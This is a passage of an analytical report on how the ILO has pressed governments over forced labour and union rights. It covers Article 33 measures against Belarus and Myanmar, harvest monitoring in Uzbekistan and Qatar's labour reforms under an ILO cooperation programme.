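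The EU withdrew Belarus's trade preferences in June 2007 because the government had not acted on the recommendations of the ILO's Commission of Inquiry. Belarus paid higher tariffs on some exports but kept the system the Commission had criticized. It mostly exported fuel and potash, for which the preferences mattered little, and it could rely on Russia for cheap energy and credit. A country that depended on exporting clothes to Europe would have had more to lose.

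For years afterwards the Governing Body preferred to continue discussions with the government. The government received an ILO mission in 2014 and set up a council for discussing union matters, and the independent unions, though harassed, still existed. The situation changed after the disputed presidential election of August 2020, when workers at several large state factories went on strike. In 2022 the authorities arrested the leaders of the Belarusian Congress of Democratic Trade Unions (BKDP), the main independent union centre, and the Supreme Court dissolved the organisation.

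Those arrested included Aliaksandr Yarashuk, the BKDP's chair and a sitting member of the ILO's Governing Body. According to Scoop's *Belarus*, the Supreme Court rejected his appeal and those of two colleagues on 24 March 2023. That same month, the Governing Body agreed to propose Article 33 measures. The Coordination Council, an opposition body, urged delegates to back the measures in its *Call for action on Belarus*, arguing that the government had ignored the Commission for more than 18 years and had responded with more repression.

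The Conference adopted the resolution on 12 June 2023 by 301 votes to 54, with 108 abstentions, according to *The ILC adopted a resolution on Belarus* (2023) by Salidarnast, a support organization run by exiled Belarusian unionists. The majority was large, but nearly a quarter of the delegates who took part abstained, so many governments did not want to take a side. According to Scoop, this was the first use of Article 33 over freedom of association. The resolution called on the Belarusian government to admit a mission with access to the imprisoned unionists. Social Europe's *ILO condemns Belarus’ violation of union rights* said the response might involve sanctions but also support for those the government was persecuting.

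### What has followed in Belarus

The ILO appointed a Special Envoy for Belarus. The authorities do not recognize his mandate, according to Pozirk's *Global Rights Index* (2026), a summary of the ITUC's annual ranking. The EU says in EEAS's *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026) that he approached the Belarusian authorities first, and that they declined to talk and then accused him over his contacts with others. The government has admitted neither the humanitarian mission nor the tripartite mission that the ILO requested.

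Members' replies to the Article 33 follow-up have varied. EEAS's *EU Statement* (2025) listed several rounds of EU sanctions on Belarus, the latest in March 2025 on people and entities responsible for abuses. But the EU began its present series of sanctions in 2020 over the election and added more over Belarus's part in Russia's war on Ukraine, so it would be hard to attribute any of them to the ILO.

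The United States has been moving in the opposite direction, with more visible results. Belarus freed 123 prisoners in December 2025 after a visit by President Trump's envoy, John Coale, and another 250 in March 2026 after Coale met the Belarusian leader, Alexander Lukashenko. Radio Tavisupleba's *ბელარუსის ხელისუფლებამ 250 პოლიტპატიმარი გაათავისუფლა*, from the Georgian service of Radio Free Europe, reported that Coale then announced an end to sanctions on two banks and the finance ministry, and the removal of the potash company Belaruskali from every sanctions list.

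The releases therefore look like the result of a trade. *Political prisoners in Belarus* (FCDO, 2026), a joint statement by the UK and 37 other states, likewise says that they followed American efforts. A European Parliament resolution of June 2026, as reported by the opposition news site Charter 97, attributed them to the regime's wish to survive economically and said that no reform had come with them. This matters for the ILO because Washington obtained the release of prisoners but did not ask for, or at least did not obtain, the return of independent unions.

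Release brought only limited freedom to two of the men. Yarashuk and Hennadz Fiadynich, the leader of another independent union, left prison in 2025 about two months before their sentences were due to end. The authorities deported them, kept their passports and stopped their pensions. On 30 March 2026 the ILO's Governing Body expressed its deepest concern and asked the government to return the passports and resume the pensions. A letter sent in the government's name, which Yarashuk says no official signed, claimed that nobody knew where his passport was.

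The prison figures also make it hard to claim success. The human rights group Viasna counted at least 842 political prisoners on 20 May 2026, after the two large releases. That June, human rights organizations reported in a joint statement, published as FIDH's *Belarus*, that more than 20 union leaders and activists were still in prison and that over 50 others had served their sentences without being cleared. Many of those others remain on official lists of "extremists" or "terrorists". The government does not publish a count of political prisoners, and Viasna works under persecution, so its figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

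One change to the law is under way, and it may make things worse. The state news agency BelTA reported that on 10 November 2026 the government sent parliament a bill to make the rules of Decree No. 2 part of the law on trade unions. The Commission wanted Belarus to amend that decree 22 years ago. The bill covers how unions register, reorganize and close. BelTA did not indicate that it would make registration easier, and did not mention the ILO.

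Unionists in exile have started asking individual governments to act. In late October 2026, Belarusian and Myanmar union leaders met Norway's tripartite ILO committee. *Belarusian trade union representatives discuss implementation of ILO Article 33 in Oslo* (Bart, 2026) reported that the aim was to work out how the decisions could take effect in practice, and conceded that there had been "no fundamental changes" inside Belarus. Salidarnast, whose director took part, published the article on its site and had good reason to report any progress.

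### Myanmar after the coup of 2021

The Conference condemned the coup in June 2021, and the Governing Body set up a second Commission of Inquiry on Myanmar the following year, this time on union rights as well as forced labour. The Commission reported in August 2023 and made 11 recommendations, which the military authorities ignored. In November 2024 the Governing Body put Article 33 measures on the Conference's agenda, and in March 2025 it agreed on a draft by consensus.

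The abuses delegates described at the 2025 Conference closely resembled those of the 1990s. In *113th International Labour Conference. UK Statement on Myanmar*, the British ambassador, Simon Manley, speaking also for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, cited reports that the army used civilians as porters, guides and human shields and made them build camps and grow food. The army has also begun conscripting people on a large scale. Convention No. 29 exempts military work under conscription laws, so conscription breaks the Convention only where soldiers seize people unlawfully or put conscripts to non-military work.

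The Conference adopted the resolution by consensus on 5 June 2025 (ITUC-Asia Pacific, *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar*, 2025). Myanmar's opposition National Unity Government said that Russia, China, Belarus and Laos had opposed it, according to the news site Tongsan. Both accounts can be right, because a chair may declare consensus when the objectors do not insist on a vote. Belarus's objection would be understandable, because it was subject to the same measures.

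The 2025 resolution targets the military authorities rather than Myanmar as a country. It asks governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with those authorities and to "disable" the military's means of committing abuses, as quoted in Fortify Rights' *International Labour Organization governing body adopts landmark measures to address abuses* (2025). It also provides for a mechanism to monitor compliance. BWI (2025) was alarmed that the draft included a possible ILO mission to check the regime's progress, but welcomed the rest.

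The regime's labour ministry replied the next day that the decision was politically motivated and would not affect any business. It also warned that the measures could worsen workers' conditions. The last two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the ministry expected foreign buyers to leave despite its assurances.

### Should the garment brands leave?

Members disagree most about trade, because they cannot easily cut the army's income without cutting workers' wages. IndustriALL (2026) wants sanctions, an end to the EU's trade preferences and a "responsible exit" by clothing brands. It argues that garment exports are an important source of foreign currency for the regime, which requires exporters to convert their earnings within 24 hours at a rate it sets. Factories operate under martial law, and some share workers' personal data with the army, which exposes the workers to conscription.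 According to IndustriALL, 54 per cent of Myanmar's clothing exports go to the EU, which also funds a programme to support manufacturing in Myanmar that unions there call a sham.

Manley gave the opposite advice. He said that Article 33 measures should not hurt workers, and that companies already in Myanmar should be able to stay if they respected human rights. Governments hesitate because hundreds of thousands of families depend on garment wages. About 450,000 people work in the sector for less than US$100 a month, around half of what they need to live on. Together they earn at most US$45 million a month, a small sum for the buyers.

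IndustriALL represents many of the people who would lose those wages, which gives its demand unusual weight. But its Myanmar affiliate's leaders are in exile, and nobody can safely poll workers in an industrial zone under martial law. It is also unclear how much the regime depends on the clothing trade, because it also earns money from gas and mining. The EU has so far kept the preferences, although it withdrew them from Myanmar over forced labour in 1997 and from Belarus over union rights in 2007. The EU imposed its sanctions on the army and its companies soon after the coup, so they can't be a response to the resolution either.

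### Releases, but no access

The regime released three prominent unionists and labour activists in October 2025 and nine more in February 2026, according to EEAS's *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026). The Commission had asked for the release of one of the first three. As with Belarus, there are other possible explanations. The regime held elections in December 2025 and January 2026, which the UN did not consider credible, and freeing prisoners around an election is an easy way to look more moderate. It also moved Aung San Suu Kyi to a designated residence, which is hard to attribute to the ILO's measures.

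The regime has not acted on anything else. At a special sitting on 6 June 2026, Myanmar had no accredited government delegation and gave no reply. In its statement that day, published by EEAS, the EU said that the releases fell short of credible progress, that armed forces and other armed groups were still imposing forced labour, and that the authorities had not yet given the guarantees an ILO mission would need. The monitoring mechanism was still not working a year after the resolution. The EU asked for adequate funding for it, which suggests that a lack of money is part of the reason.

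### The three cases against the four questions

| | Myanmar, 2000 | Belarus, 2023 | Myanmar, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the Commission's report | Two years | Nineteen years | Under two years |
| Conference decision | Recorded vote | 301 to 54, 108 abstentions | Consensus |
| Change in law | Orders in 1999 and 2000, a new act in 2012 | None towards the Conventions | None known |
| Change in practice, and who measured it | Boys discharged from the army, followed up by an ILO officer; forced labour fell during the opening | Some prisoners freed, counted by human rights groups | Twelve or more activists freed, noted by the EU |
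| Other pressures | US and EU sanctions, the generals' own road map | EU sanctions, American deals for prisoners | Sanctions, civil war, a staged election |
| Did it last? | Until the coup of 2021 | Arrests continue | Too early to say |

The first Myanmar case looks like the exception in the table, mainly because of what the government was willing to accept. In 2002 the generals let an ILO official live in the country, whereas Belarus will not speak to the Special Envoy. The ILO still has an office in Yangon, whose staff work under extremely difficult conditions, in Manley's words, but it has no agreement with the current regime that would protect a villager who complained.

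One possible reason the generals were more accommodating then is that forced labour was not essential to their hold on power, so they could give up some of it, or at least let someone count it. Independent unions, by contrast, led strikes against Lukashenko in 2020 and against the Myanmar army in 2021. A ruler who sees a union as a threat to his survival is unlikely to legalize it in exchange for readmission to ILO programmes. If this explanation is right, Article 33 is more likely to curb abuses that a regime finds convenient than to stop it from removing its opponents.

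Three cases are far too few to test this, and they are not typical. The Conference turns to Article 33 only after reports, hearings and a Commission have all failed, so it uses the article against the governments least likely to yield. A poor record at this stage is therefore weak evidence about the earlier ones. The prospect of Article 33 may still have influenced governments that never reached it, such as Guatemala's, whose ministers may have had Myanmar and Belarus in mind when they negotiated.

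## Ending state-organized forced labour in Uzbekistan's cotton harvest

Uzbekistan's government ran one of the world's largest systems of forced labour for decades, but the ILO never set up a Commission of Inquiry to investigate it. In 2013 the government let ILO observers in, and from 2015 to 2021 the ILO reported on every harvest. Independent Uzbek activists distrusted these reports at first, but by the 2021 harvest they agreed with the main finding that the central government had stopped forcing people to pick cotton.

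### How quotas put teachers in the fields

The system came from Soviet central planning. Farmers leased their land from the state and had to grow a fixed amount of cotton and sell it at a price the state set. The central government divided the national target among regions and districts, whose governors, called hokims, had to deliver their share. Farmers couldn't pay enough at the official price to attract the pickers they needed, so hokims ordered schools, colleges, hospitals, banks and state companies to send people. Students who refused risked expulsion, and employees risked dismissal. Neighbourhood officials could threaten poor families with the loss of benefits. People who could afford it paid someone to go in their place.

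The World Bank estimated that between 2.2 million and 3 million people picked cotton in 2014, according to 24.kg's *Uzbekistan plans to completely phase out manual cotton picking* (2026). Campaigners estimated that officials coerced about a million people a year, according to Asia-Plus' *Human rights activists call for pressure on Uzbekistan* (2017). Most of the others presumably picked cotton for the money. The harvest took teachers out of schools and staff out of clinics for weeks. Dilshoda Shodmonova, who later monitored the harvest for the ILO, recalled missing many classes as a schoolgirl because of it.

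### Criticism, boycott and loans

Uzbekistan ratified Convention No. 29 in 1992 and No. 105 in 1997. No. 105 prohibits forced labour as a way of mobilizing workers for economic development, which closely matches the cotton system. The government also ratified the two child labour Conventions in 2008 and 2009, but kept sending children to the fields. The Committee of Experts criticized this repeatedly. The Conference Committee publicly questioned the government in 2010, 2011 and 2013, and asked it to accept an observer mission. The government refused until 2013, when it let the ILO observe the harvest, but only to look for child labour.

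Meanwhile, the Cotton Campaign, a coalition of human rights groups, unions and business associations, was coordinating a boycott in which clothing brands pledged not to use Uzbek cotton. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cotton Campaign ends call for global boycott of Uzbek cotton* (2022) dates the boycott from 2009 and counts 331 companies, while 24.kg dates it from 2011.

These pressures had some effect under Islam Karimov, who had ruled since before independence. In 2012 the government largely stopped sending younger schoolchildren to the harvest, but it replaced them with older students and public employees. In 2015 the ILO's monitors found no systematic use of child labour, although the US Labor Department's *2015 Findings on the Worst Forms of Child Labor* reported that some local officials were still mobilizing children, including college students. The rest of the forced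 labour system remained in place.

The World Bank was lending Uzbekistan money for farming, irrigation and schools, and campaigners alleged that some of its projects were linked to forced labour. In 2014 the Bank signed an agreement for the ILO to monitor child and forced labour. This is known as third-party monitoring because the ILO was neither the lender nor the borrower. The Bank had some leverage, since it could suspend the loans if it found forced labour in project areas. A trust fund that the Bank had set up with support from the EU, the United States and Switzerland paid for the monitors. The Bank continued lending after it announced in November 2015 that the monitors had found no conclusive information that beneficiaries of its projects had used child or forced labour (World Bank 2015).

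Karimov died in September 2016. His successor, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, had overseen cotton harvests as prime minister since 2003. Uzbekistan also ratified Convention No. 87, on union rights, in 2016. In late September 2017, with the harvest under way and in the same week as Mirziyoyev's first speech to the UN General Assembly, the government ordered students, teachers and medical staff home from the fields. Some local officials still sent public employees to pick cotton or collected money from them to pay substitutes. In 2020 a presidential decree abolished state cotton quotas and prices, and repeated use of forced labour became a crime. The Cotton Campaign ended its call for a boycott on 10 March 2022 (Cotton Campaign, 2022).

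### Counting people who are afraid to answer

The ILO's estimates for 2015 to 2020 come from its *2020 third-party monitoring of child labour and forced labour* (2021), and its 2021 estimate comes from the news site Kun.uz. *Measuring Forced Labour in an Authoritarian Context* (Lasslett and Gstrein, 2018), an outside review, gives the size of the earlier samples.

| Harvest | ILO interviews | Estimated share of pickers coerced |
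|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9,620 | 14% |
| 2016 | About 1,700 | No comparable figure |
| 2017 | Over 3,000, and a phone poll of about 800 | 13% |
| 2018 | Over 11,000 | 7% |
| 2019 | Over 7,000 | 6% |
| 2020 | About 9,000 | 4% |
| 2021 | 11,000 | 1% |

If the ILO's estimates of 2.6 million pickers in 2017 and 2 million in 2020 are right, the number working under coercion fell from about 340,000 to about 80,000. But the early figures are uncertain, because an ILO survey reported in Innovation Forum's *Forced labour still picks Uzbek's cotton* put the coerced share at one third, more than twice the 14 per cent at the start of the series. The two figures may differ mainly in how they treat people who went reluctantly, under social pressure, but were not threatened.

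The 13 per cent figure for 2017 is particularly weak. The ILO's chief adviser in Uzbekistan had invited Lasslett, a criminologist, to review the work. Lasslett and Gstrein found that the ILO had designed the phone poll to measure how far people knew and used official complaint channels, such as those of the labour ministry, rather than forced labour. Men made up 68 per cent of respondents, although more than 70 per cent of pickers were women. Interviewers asked 25 questions in about ten minutes, on phone lines that many Uzbeks assumed the security services were tapping. In the fields, a representative of the state-aligned trade union federation travelled with each ILO expert. The reviewers sent the ILO questions about these problems and got no reply.

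The ILO's later surveys were better in several ways. For its 2020 phone survey, it interviewed 8,000 people, balanced by region and sex, and asked about forced labour indirectly. Interviewers read half the respondents four ordinary statements, such as having visited a doctor or watched soap operas, and asked only how many were true of them. The other half heard the same four and a fifth, about picking cotton for fear of losing a job, pay or benefits. If the first group averaged 2.0 and the second 2.1, about 10 per cent of people would have picked cotton out of fear, without anyone having to admit it to an interviewer. The interviewers then repeated the exercise with a new list, swapping the two groups' roles.

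This protects respondents but gives imprecise results. About 13 per cent of adults aged 18 to 50 picked cotton in 2020, so 4 per cent of pickers is about half of one per cent of everyone the ILO surveyed. That would produce a gap of 0.005 between the two averages. By a rough calculation, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.02. If the estimate depends on this technique alone, the ILO had no good basis for announcing that forced labour had fallen by a third between 2019 and 2020. The decline over the whole period is more believable, because people with no reason to flatter the government also reported it.

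### Why the activists' findings were worse

Independent monitors worked without permission and at some risk, relying on testimony, leaked orders and visits to the fields. One of them, Uktam Pardaev, said the authorities detained him for 15 days and fined him over his work. The Cotton Campaign's *ILO Report Reaffirms Forced Labor in Uzbekistan* (2015) cited the monitors and the ILO together as showing that the government had forced more than a million people to grow and pick cotton. The ILO itself had concluded more cautiously that there was a "real, and not merely theoretical" risk of forced labour.

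The estimates differed partly because of who was asking. A nurse who would tell an activist she trusted that her hospital had ordered her to the fields might say she had volunteered if a state union official was nearby. Coverage also differed, because in 2015 the ILO monitored ten regions and left the others to the government. Activists looked for abuses, which is a good way to prove that officials were giving orders but not to estimate a national percentage, and their figure of a million was an extrapolation. The ILO could sample the whole country but had to get honest answers from frightened people, so its early estimates are more likely to be too low than too high.

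The gap narrowed as the ILO brought activists into its teams, eight in 2018 and 16 by 2020. One of them, Azam Farmonov, had spent 11 years in prison. By 2020 the labour ministry was issuing official badges to him and the others. The arrangement gave the ILO better information, but it also put some of the government's best-informed critics inside a project the government had agreed to. Uzbek Forum for Human Rights' *Unfinished work in the fight against forced labor* (2020) still documented pickers from the police, the army, utilities and banks in the 2019 harvest. Because the organization had reported these cases, its finding of no forced labour imposed by the central government in 2021 was strong evidence, and the Cotton Campaign ended the boycott on that basis.

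### What explains the timing

The change of president best explains why the government recalled people from the fields in 2017. By then the Experts had been criticizing the system for years, the boycott was at least six years old, and the Bank's agreement with the ILO had been in force for three. None of this had got adults out of the fields under Karimov. Mirziyoyev had helped run the old system, so a change of economic plan seems more likely than a sudden change of conviction.

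The president wanted foreign investment and a textile industry. Uzbekistan had mostly exported raw cotton fibre, which traders could sell to spinners in countries where the boycott had little effect. A garment maker that hopes to supply Western brands can't avoid the boycott so easily. Uzbekistan banned exports of raw fibre from 2020, and the number of textile firms grew from about 1,000 in 2016 to more than 10,000 by September 2026, according to the Turkish news report *Özbekistan, 2026'da 5 milyon ton pamuk hasadıyla rekor kırdı* (2026). The boycott therefore probably cost Uzbekistan more under the new plan than when it mostly exported raw fibre. This helps explain why the president chose to reform cotton and let activists check the results, but not why he did so when he did.

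The World Bank's loans mainly explain how the ILO gained access to monitor the harvest for forced labour as well as child labour while Karimov was still in power. But the Bank kept lending in years when campaigners counted a million forced pickers, so the government had little reason to fear a suspension.

The ILO's criticism, along with the growing boycott, probably helped to get young children out of the fields. Its larger contribution came after 2017, when it trained labour inspectors, helped the government run hotlines, brought officials and activists into regular meetings, and published figures on where coercion persisted. This monitoring helped the president find out whether hokims (local governors) far from the capital were obeying his orders to reform. The ILO's findings should be read with caution, because the government could show them to investors and the ILO was judging a programme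 it was helping to run. In its report on the 2020 harvest, the ILO recommended that companies buy Uzbek cotton responsibly, a year before the Cotton Campaign was satisfied.

Higher pay also attracted more volunteers. Pickers earned 200 soums a kilogram in 2015 and 1,000 to 1,500 in 2020, though inflation offset part of the increase. The pandemic helped in 2020 by sending migrant workers home from Russia and elsewhere, so some of that year's improvement was not due to policy.

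### The harvests of 2025 and 2026

The reform has lasted nine years so far, with relapses. Nobody has published an estimate comparable with the ILO's since the 2021 harvest, so the evidence for recent years consists of individual cases. In October 2025, 32 employees of a library centre in the Bukhara region picked cotton and then signed a statement that they had gone voluntarily on their day off. The labour inspectorate didn't believe them and penalized the head of the centre, according to the Uzbek Forum's *Will Uzbekistan Finally Solve the Problem of Forced Labor Through Mechanization?* (2026). Banks quietly told staff to pick at weekends or pay for a substitute. A teacher quoted in *Forced Labor In Central Asian Cotton Fields Disrupts Schools, Hospitals* (2025) said that staff had been ordered to say they came voluntarily. An inspectorate under Karimov is unlikely to have punished a manager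 for this, but the claims of voluntary work suggest that some officials have learned what to tell monitors.

The quotas that led to forced labour have survived the 2020 decree. Farmers must still grow set amounts of cotton on designated land, and hokims must still meet daily targets. Farmers now deliver the crop to clusters, private companies that process cotton. Human Rights Watch (2026) and the Uzbek Forum interviewed 75 farmers and found that officials threatened them and took away their land, and that some clusters paid late or not at all. The state has largely stopped coercing pickers, but it still coerces the people who hire them. When pickers are scarce, as The Diplomat's *Pickers and Clusters* (2025) reports they were in the 2024 harvest, a hokim risks punishment whether he misses his target or forces people to pick in order to meet it.

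Farmers and pickers have little chance to bargain over any of this. The ILO noted in its 2020 report that activists had trouble registering their organizations, although the authorities registered two after that harvest. Workers at a cotton cluster, Indorama Agro, formed an independent union in 2021, but pressure from managers and officials kept it from establishing itself. In February 2026, nearly a decade after Uzbekistan ratified Convention No. 87, the Cotton Campaign was still asking the government to let farmers organize freely (*New Report Shows State Coercion Of Farmers Creates Risk Of Forced Labor*, 2026).

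In 2026 Uzbekistan harvested more than 5 million tonnes, a record since independence. The agriculture minister, Ibrokhim Abdurakhmonov, said that his ministry had not instructed anyone to force people to pick, which doesn't rule out pressure from hokims. He also said that machines would pick the whole crop from 2027. In 2013 the government promised to mechanize 80 to 90 per cent of the harvest by 2016, but it missed that target. If it succeeds this time, officials will have no reason to force people to pick, but many rural women will lose their wages. In 2020, 60 per cent of pickers told the ILO that the harvest was their only cash income that year.

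## Qatar: a complaint closed in return for a cooperation programme

Lenders and Western governments paid for the ILO's monitors in Uzbekistan, whereas in Qatar the government that unions had accused paid for the ILO's work, as part of a settlement that spared it a Commission of Inquiry. Qatar then rewrote much of its labour law before hosting the 2022 World Cup, but critics accused the ILO of going easy on a country that was paying it.

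### The sponsor's power

Qatar is a gas-rich monarchy of about 3 million people, nearly 90 per cent of them migrants. Like its Gulf neighbours, it admitted workers under a sponsorship system called kafala. An employer sponsored each worker's residence permit, and the worker needed the sponsor's consent to change jobs and an exit permit to leave the country. Many workers had borrowed money to pay recruiters. Some employers kept workers' passports or replaced the contracts they had signed at home with worse ones. A worker who was not paid could therefore neither change employers nor go home.

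Unions called this forced labour even though the workers had come by choice. Convention No. 29 covers work that a person does "under the menace of any penalty" and has not offered to do voluntarily. Someone who agreed to take a job has not necessarily agreed to stay in it unpaid. Human Rights Watch (2012) spoke to ten labourers at sites linked to the World Cup, which FIFA had awarded to Qatar in 2010. All ten had paid large recruitment fees. Some said that employers withheld their wages or would not let them go home unless they paid money they did not have.

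The ITUC and BWI filed an Article 24 representation over Convention No. 29 in January 2013. WRVO's *Will Qatar's World Cup Games Be Played Over Workers' Bodies?* (2013) recounted a Guardian series on the building sites, published that September, which included a forecast that construction would leave 4,000 migrants dead. In June 2014 worker delegates at the Conference filed an Article 26 complaint that also covered Convention No. 81 on labour inspection. They could not base it on the lack of independent unions, because Qatar had not ratified Conventions Nos 87 and 98.

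### Three years under threat

The Governing Body took more than three years to decide against a Commission. In March 2015 it postponed the question until November. Dorsey (2015), in *ILO victory boosts Qatari hopes*, attributed this largely to African, Asian and Latin American members. Sharan Burrow, then head of the ITUC, accused Qatar of using its "financial muscle" to delay the decision, and the migrants' home governments of refusing to stand up for their own people. Those governments also had money at stake, because migrants send part of their wages home. In 2025 workers in Qatar sent home 43 billion riyals, about US$12 billion, according to the newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed.

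Qatar's government also faced resistance at home. Dorsey reported that many citizens, who were only 12 per cent of the population, feared that rights at work would lead to demands for political rights.

In March 2016 the Governing Body gave Qatar a year to reform, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A new law on entry, exit and residence took effect that December. The government presented it as the end of kafala, but workers still had to appeal if an employer would not let them leave. The government's figures on these appeals are hard to trust. It first reported 213 refusals among 761 appeals over about two months, then told the ILO that it had rejected two of 2,958, according to *Threat of Commission of Inquiry eases* (2017), published by the advocacy group Migrant-Rights.org.

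In March 2017 the Governing Body postponed its decision again, until November. In August Qatar passed a law on domestic workers and another setting up committees to resolve labour disputes. In October it announced 36 worker-protection agreements with countries that supply much of its labour, Gulf Times reported. The same month Burrow agreed to recommend withdrawing the complaint, and the ITUC stopped asking FIFA to move the tournament.

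On 8 November 2017 the Governing Body unanimously closed the case after a 45-minute meeting, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO closes workers' complaint against World Cup host Qatar*. Catelene Passchier, speaking for the workers' group, supported the agreement but warned about "nice words". Each postponement had given Qatar a date by which it needed something to show, and the timing of its laws and agreements fits those dates closely. Closing the case removed that pressure. Delegates could still file a new complaint, but would have had to start from the beginning.

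### What Qatar promised and what it paid

The programme was to run from 2018 to 2020. The ILO's *Complaint concerning non-observance by Qatar of the Forced Labour Convention* (2017) lists its aims as better payment of wages, stronger inspection and safety, fairer recruitment and a contract system to replace kafala, action against forced labour, and "promotion of the workers' voice". Qatar promised to let workers leave the country after reasonable notice, to set a minimum wage for everyone and to renew residence permits directly with workers. The ILO would help migrants file complaints and would report to the Governing Body every November. Migrant-Rights.org welcomed the plan but noted that it did not mention freedom of association, which unions had stressed.

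The ILO opened its Doha office on 30 April 2018. Qatar paid US$25 million for the office and the programme. Swissinfo's *Qatar heads UN labour conference despite poor rights record* described the sum as unusually large and not publicly announced when the deal was made. The ILO replied, in a statement reported by Doha News, that the money covered six years, that the details had been on its website, and that it ran 40 projects in 24 countries on the same model.

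A second phase of the programme ran from July 2021 to December 2023, and in March 2024 Qatar and the ILO agreed on four more years. Qatar is paying US$19 million for the extension, according to The Geneva Observer's *#172 THE G|O BRIEFING, MARCH 7, 2024* (2024). That is slightly more per year than before.

### The new laws

Most of the dates below come from *Labour reforms in Qatar* (2022), a staff note from the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), and from Qadri (2022), in *Qatar Labour Reforms Ahead of the FIFA 2022 World Cup*.

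| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Private employers must pay wages through Qatari banks within seven days of the due date (the Wage Protection System) |
| September 2018 | Most workers no longer need exit permits |
| January 2020 | Almost all remaining workers, including domestic workers, no longer need them |
| September 2020 | Workers can change jobs without their employer's consent |
| March 2021 | Minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month (about US$275), plus 500 for housing and 300 for food if the employer does not provide them |
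| May 2021 | No outdoor work from 10 a.m. to 3.30 p.m. between 1 June and 15 September, or at any time when a heat index that includes humidity, wind and sun exceeds 32.1°C |

Qatar had wage protection before the programme began, but the ILO helped to strengthen it. After the Governing Body closed the complaint, Qatar made changes to exit permits, job mobility and the minimum wage that addressed the complaint's central issues. The timing is good evidence against the idea that Qatar promised reforms only to escape an inquiry.

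### Who measured what changed

The ILO's figures for the early years are encouraging. More than 240,000 people, about a tenth of the workforce, changed jobs in the first year after the law allowed it. The minimum wage raised basic pay for about 280,000 workers, 13 per cent of those in the private sector. In summer 2021 inspectors closed more than 338 companies for breaking the heat rules. PACE got these figures from the ILO's Doha office, which helped draft the note, and some probably came from ministry records. They also leave out workers who tried to change jobs and failed. PACE reported that some employers retaliated by cancelling workers' identity cards or accusing them of absconding.

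Unpaid wages remained the most common problem. The Wage Protection System covered 96 per cent of eligible workers in 2020, up from 58 per cent a year earlier, but it only detects late payment. By August 2022 a state fund had paid US$160 million to about 37,000 workers. The average of about US$4,300 each is more than a year of the minimum basic wage, so many employers had probably owed money for months. Also in August 2022, the authorities arrested at least 60 foreign workers who had demonstrated over unpaid wages, and deported some of them.

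Outside groups were more critical. Amnesty International found in May 2022 that thousands of migrants still faced wage theft, unsafe conditions and sometimes insurmountable barriers to changing jobs. Equidem, a labour-rights organization that Qadri runs, documented discrimination, illegal recruitment charges and surveillance at hotels that were World Cup partners. Like the activists' findings in Uzbekistan, these reports show that abuses occurred but not how common they were nationally, and nobody made a reliable estimate before the reforms.

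The figures on deaths are even harder to interpret. The ILO counted 50 work-related deaths and 506 severe injuries in 2020. The Guardian reported in 2021 that more than 6,500 South Asian migrants had died in Qatar since it won the right to host the tournament. Wahl's *The Qatar Chronicles, Part I* reports that Amnesty cited official data on 15,021 deaths of non-Qataris in a decade. The ILO figure covers a single year and includes only deaths that the records linked to work. The larger figures cover every cause of death, and Amnesty's also covers all ages and occupations.

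Qatari officials replied that the death rate was within the expected range. Fifteen thousand deaths over ten years, in a population of roughly two million, is fewer than one per thousand people a year, which is low. But most migrants are young and must pass a medical check before they arrive, so a low rate proves little. Amnesty found that Qatar had not properly investigated up to 70 per cent of migrant workers' deaths. Without those investigations, nobody can say how many people died of heat or exhaustion. The ILO urged Qatar to look more closely at deaths that might be work-related but were not classified that way.

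### Why Qatar changed its laws

Qatar's explanations for its reforms have shifted. In 2017 its Government Communications Office said that it had developed the programme "in light of the ILO complaint". Its International Media Office's *Labour Rights in Qatar* credits the World Cup with accelerating change. In May 2026 Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, reporting a Qatari statement to a UN migration forum, described the reforms as an investment in economic stability and not a response to international pressure.

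The 2017 explanation deserves the most weight because it came closest to the events and a government gains little by admitting that it acted under pressure. Qadri also attributes the reforms to the threat of a formal inquiry. But the complaint drew much of its force from the tournament, which brought journalists and campaigners to Qatar and gave everyone a deadline. Qatar also had another reason to seek goodwill abroad, since Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt had cut ties with it in June 2017. The ILO's contribution is clearest in the content of the laws. For example, its research with the government and the tournament's organizers informed the heat rules.

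### After the World Cup

The main laws have survived. In its May 2026 statement Qatar still listed the end of exit permits, freer job changes and the minimum wage among its achievements. An attempt to weaken them began before the tournament. In February 2021 the Shura Council, a legislative advisory body, recommended new limits on changing employers and leaving the country.

The picture in practice is less reassuring. Human Rights Watch (2023) interviewed two dozen Indian, Kenyan and Nepali migrants and reported escalating wage theft and no compensation for past abuses. That November, the ILO said the labour ministry was still committed to reform but "significant challenges" remained, according to a summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Qatar* (2023). By March 2024 the minimum wage had not risen in three years. The programme's new phase gave more attention to skilled migrants,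 women's employment and jobs for Qataris in private firms, and did not include the centre for migrant workers that BWI had proposed.

Workers still have limited power to enforce the laws themselves. As of June 2023, migrants could not form or join unions. The ILO promoted joint committees of elected workers and an equal number of managers, but by October 2022 only 40 companies with about 30,000 employees had them. A law of June 2026 made the committees compulsory in companies with 100 or more workers, according to Zawya's *Qatar introduces major labor law reforms to boost market efficiency*. The ITF, the global transport workers' federation, welcomed the requirement. Adly (2026), in *Qatar charts new course with 6-year labour strategy*, reported a plan to extend workplace representation to nearly 900,000 workers.

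Under the same law, a strike now needs ministerial approval and should not last more than six working days, and the employer may bring in temporary replacements if the minister agrees, according to The National Law Review's *Qatar Introduces Significant Amendments to the Labour Law*. A joint committee can complain about late wages, but its members have little to bargain with if the company ignores them.

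### Did the money buy access or silence?

The best evidence for cooperation is the work the ILO could do inside Qatar. Its office hosted five liaison officers from global unions in a country where migrants could not unionize, and it helped in cases involving more than 11,000 workers. It also published findings that embarrassed the Qatari government, such as an independent assessment of the wage system in 2019 and the 2021 study of injuries. A Commission of Inquiry could not have done the daily work. ILO officials said they had won improvements through careful negotiation, which public criticism would have hindered.

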